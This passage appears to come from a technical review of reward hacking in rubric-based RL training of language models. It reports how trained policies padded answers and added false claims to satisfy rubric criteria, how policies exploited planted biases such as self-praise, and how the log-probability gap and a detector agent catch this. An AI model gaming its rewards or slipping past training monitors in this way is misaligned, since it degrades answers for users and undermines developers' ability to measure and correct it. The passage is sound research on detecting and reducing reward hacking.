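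- The answer meets part of a criterion. It names air pressure as the cause, for instance, but the criterion also asks why food takes longer to cook.
- The checker fills in something the answer never states, such as the link between pressure and altitude.
- The answer is on the right topic but makes a different claim from the one in the criterion.

The weak checker gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. More than a third of the mistakes involved criteria with several parts, which suggests that developers should split such criteria before training.

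### When the rubric leaves things out

A policy can exploit what a rubric fails to mention, even if the checker applies the rubric perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel of three models pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained policy and one from the policy trained with the strong checker. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it.

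The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly. As with Wu's summed rewards, the policy gained reward by adding material, and its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

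The judges' instructions probably exaggerate the decline. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also rated conciseness before giving an overall rating. A patient who wanted as much detail as possible might mind the extra length less, but the extra errors just as much.

The result was milder with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding errors and unwanted content. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31%, but its overall rating without the rubric still fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A benchmark that also consists of rubrics can therefore miss this kind of reward hacking, even if it is independent.

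Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different rubrics, so they can't say how much the imbalance contributed. The obvious thing to try is adding criteria that penalize padding and false claims. Human comments on answers from late in training could supply some of them.

### Limiting what each reward can earn

Another way to reduce reward hacking is to stop the policy from relying on any one part of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all the sampled answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

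With the full example rubric from the section on criteria, answer A beats answer B by 0.59 to 0.41. If dropout removes the criterion about naming air pressure, B wins by 0.63 to 0.37. An answer that depends on one heavily weighted criterion therefore gets an unreliable reward, while an answer that does well on most criteria keeps its lead. Averaged over many steps, dropout changes only the scale of the comparison between answers, so it works by adding noise. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

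They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies every 20 steps on questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak score from Claude and its average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
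| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late average by up to 7 points in science and up to 3 in medicine, where the largest gain was for a smaller policy. But quality still fell after its peak, by 16.4 points in science with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the best late average in the table, so dropout is most useful to developers who don't know when to stop training.

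Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved results further in both subjects. Dropping 60% of the criteria individually did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

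Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. The late average in medicine fell to 27.0, lower than with no intervention. This supports the concern that weighting rewards by how much they vary can direct training towards whatever the policy is learning to game.

Claude graded answers against the benchmarks' own rubrics, so this study measures exploitation of the checker better than exploitation of gaps in a rubric. Dropping criteria from a rubric doesn't test for criteria that were never written.

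*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate limit on each category-specific reward. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards, one for resembling a reference reply in wording and one for matching its intent (asking a question, for example). They measured quality independently by averaging other automatic scores for wording and diversity. When they trained a policy on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. The reward value at which quality peaked changed when they considered the two rewards together, because the rewards are correlated.

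Their method tries to bring each reward up to its limit and no further, while keeping drift small. In one version, the policy maximizes:

−drift + Σᵢ μᵢ × (average rewardᵢ − limitᵢ)

During training, the weight μᵢ rises while reward i is below its limit and falls when the reward exceeds it. If the weight can go negative, the method pushes the reward back down to the limit. Otherwise, the weight stops at zero, and the reward may keep rising as a side effect of improving the others. Moskovitz and colleagues report that staying within the limits improved quality.

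Applied to Wu's rewards, this method would stop rewarding completeness once longer answers no longer helped readers, whereas a fixed weight of 0.3 keeps rewarding it. But finding the limits requires an independent judge. The researchers found them either by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs or by searching during a single run. The limits also apply to averages, so a policy could stay within them by writing some overlong answers and some terse ones. These experiments did not test the method on reward models trained on human error labels, since neither of the two rewards came from people's judgements of answers.

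### Detecting reward hacking during training

Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

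If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when to stop training with the weak checker.

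The gap can show when the policy stops learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but it can't detect criteria missing from the rubric. With the strong checker, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the detection of reward hacking by planting known biases in the reward. One judge scored each answer without the planted bias, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as praise for itself. Because the researchers recorded both parts of the reward, they could estimate when hacking began, which they defined as the point where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

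Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means good answers had it more often than poor ones.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
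| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Output format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Blessings | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

Policies generally discovered a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded was correlated with good answers, probably because training on the clean reward was already making that feature more common. Hacking could seriously degrade the policy's answers. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

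The detector is a language-model agent that sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the change began. Its estimates of the starting point were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them from the format bias, where hacking developed gradually. The best general coding agent was off by 198 steps in total. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases, because an answer containing self-praise may look normal until it is compared with earlier answers.

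All six runs contained reward hacking with a single planted cause, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could tell apart several naturally occurring biases at once. The developer also still has to change the reward after the agent reports a problem.
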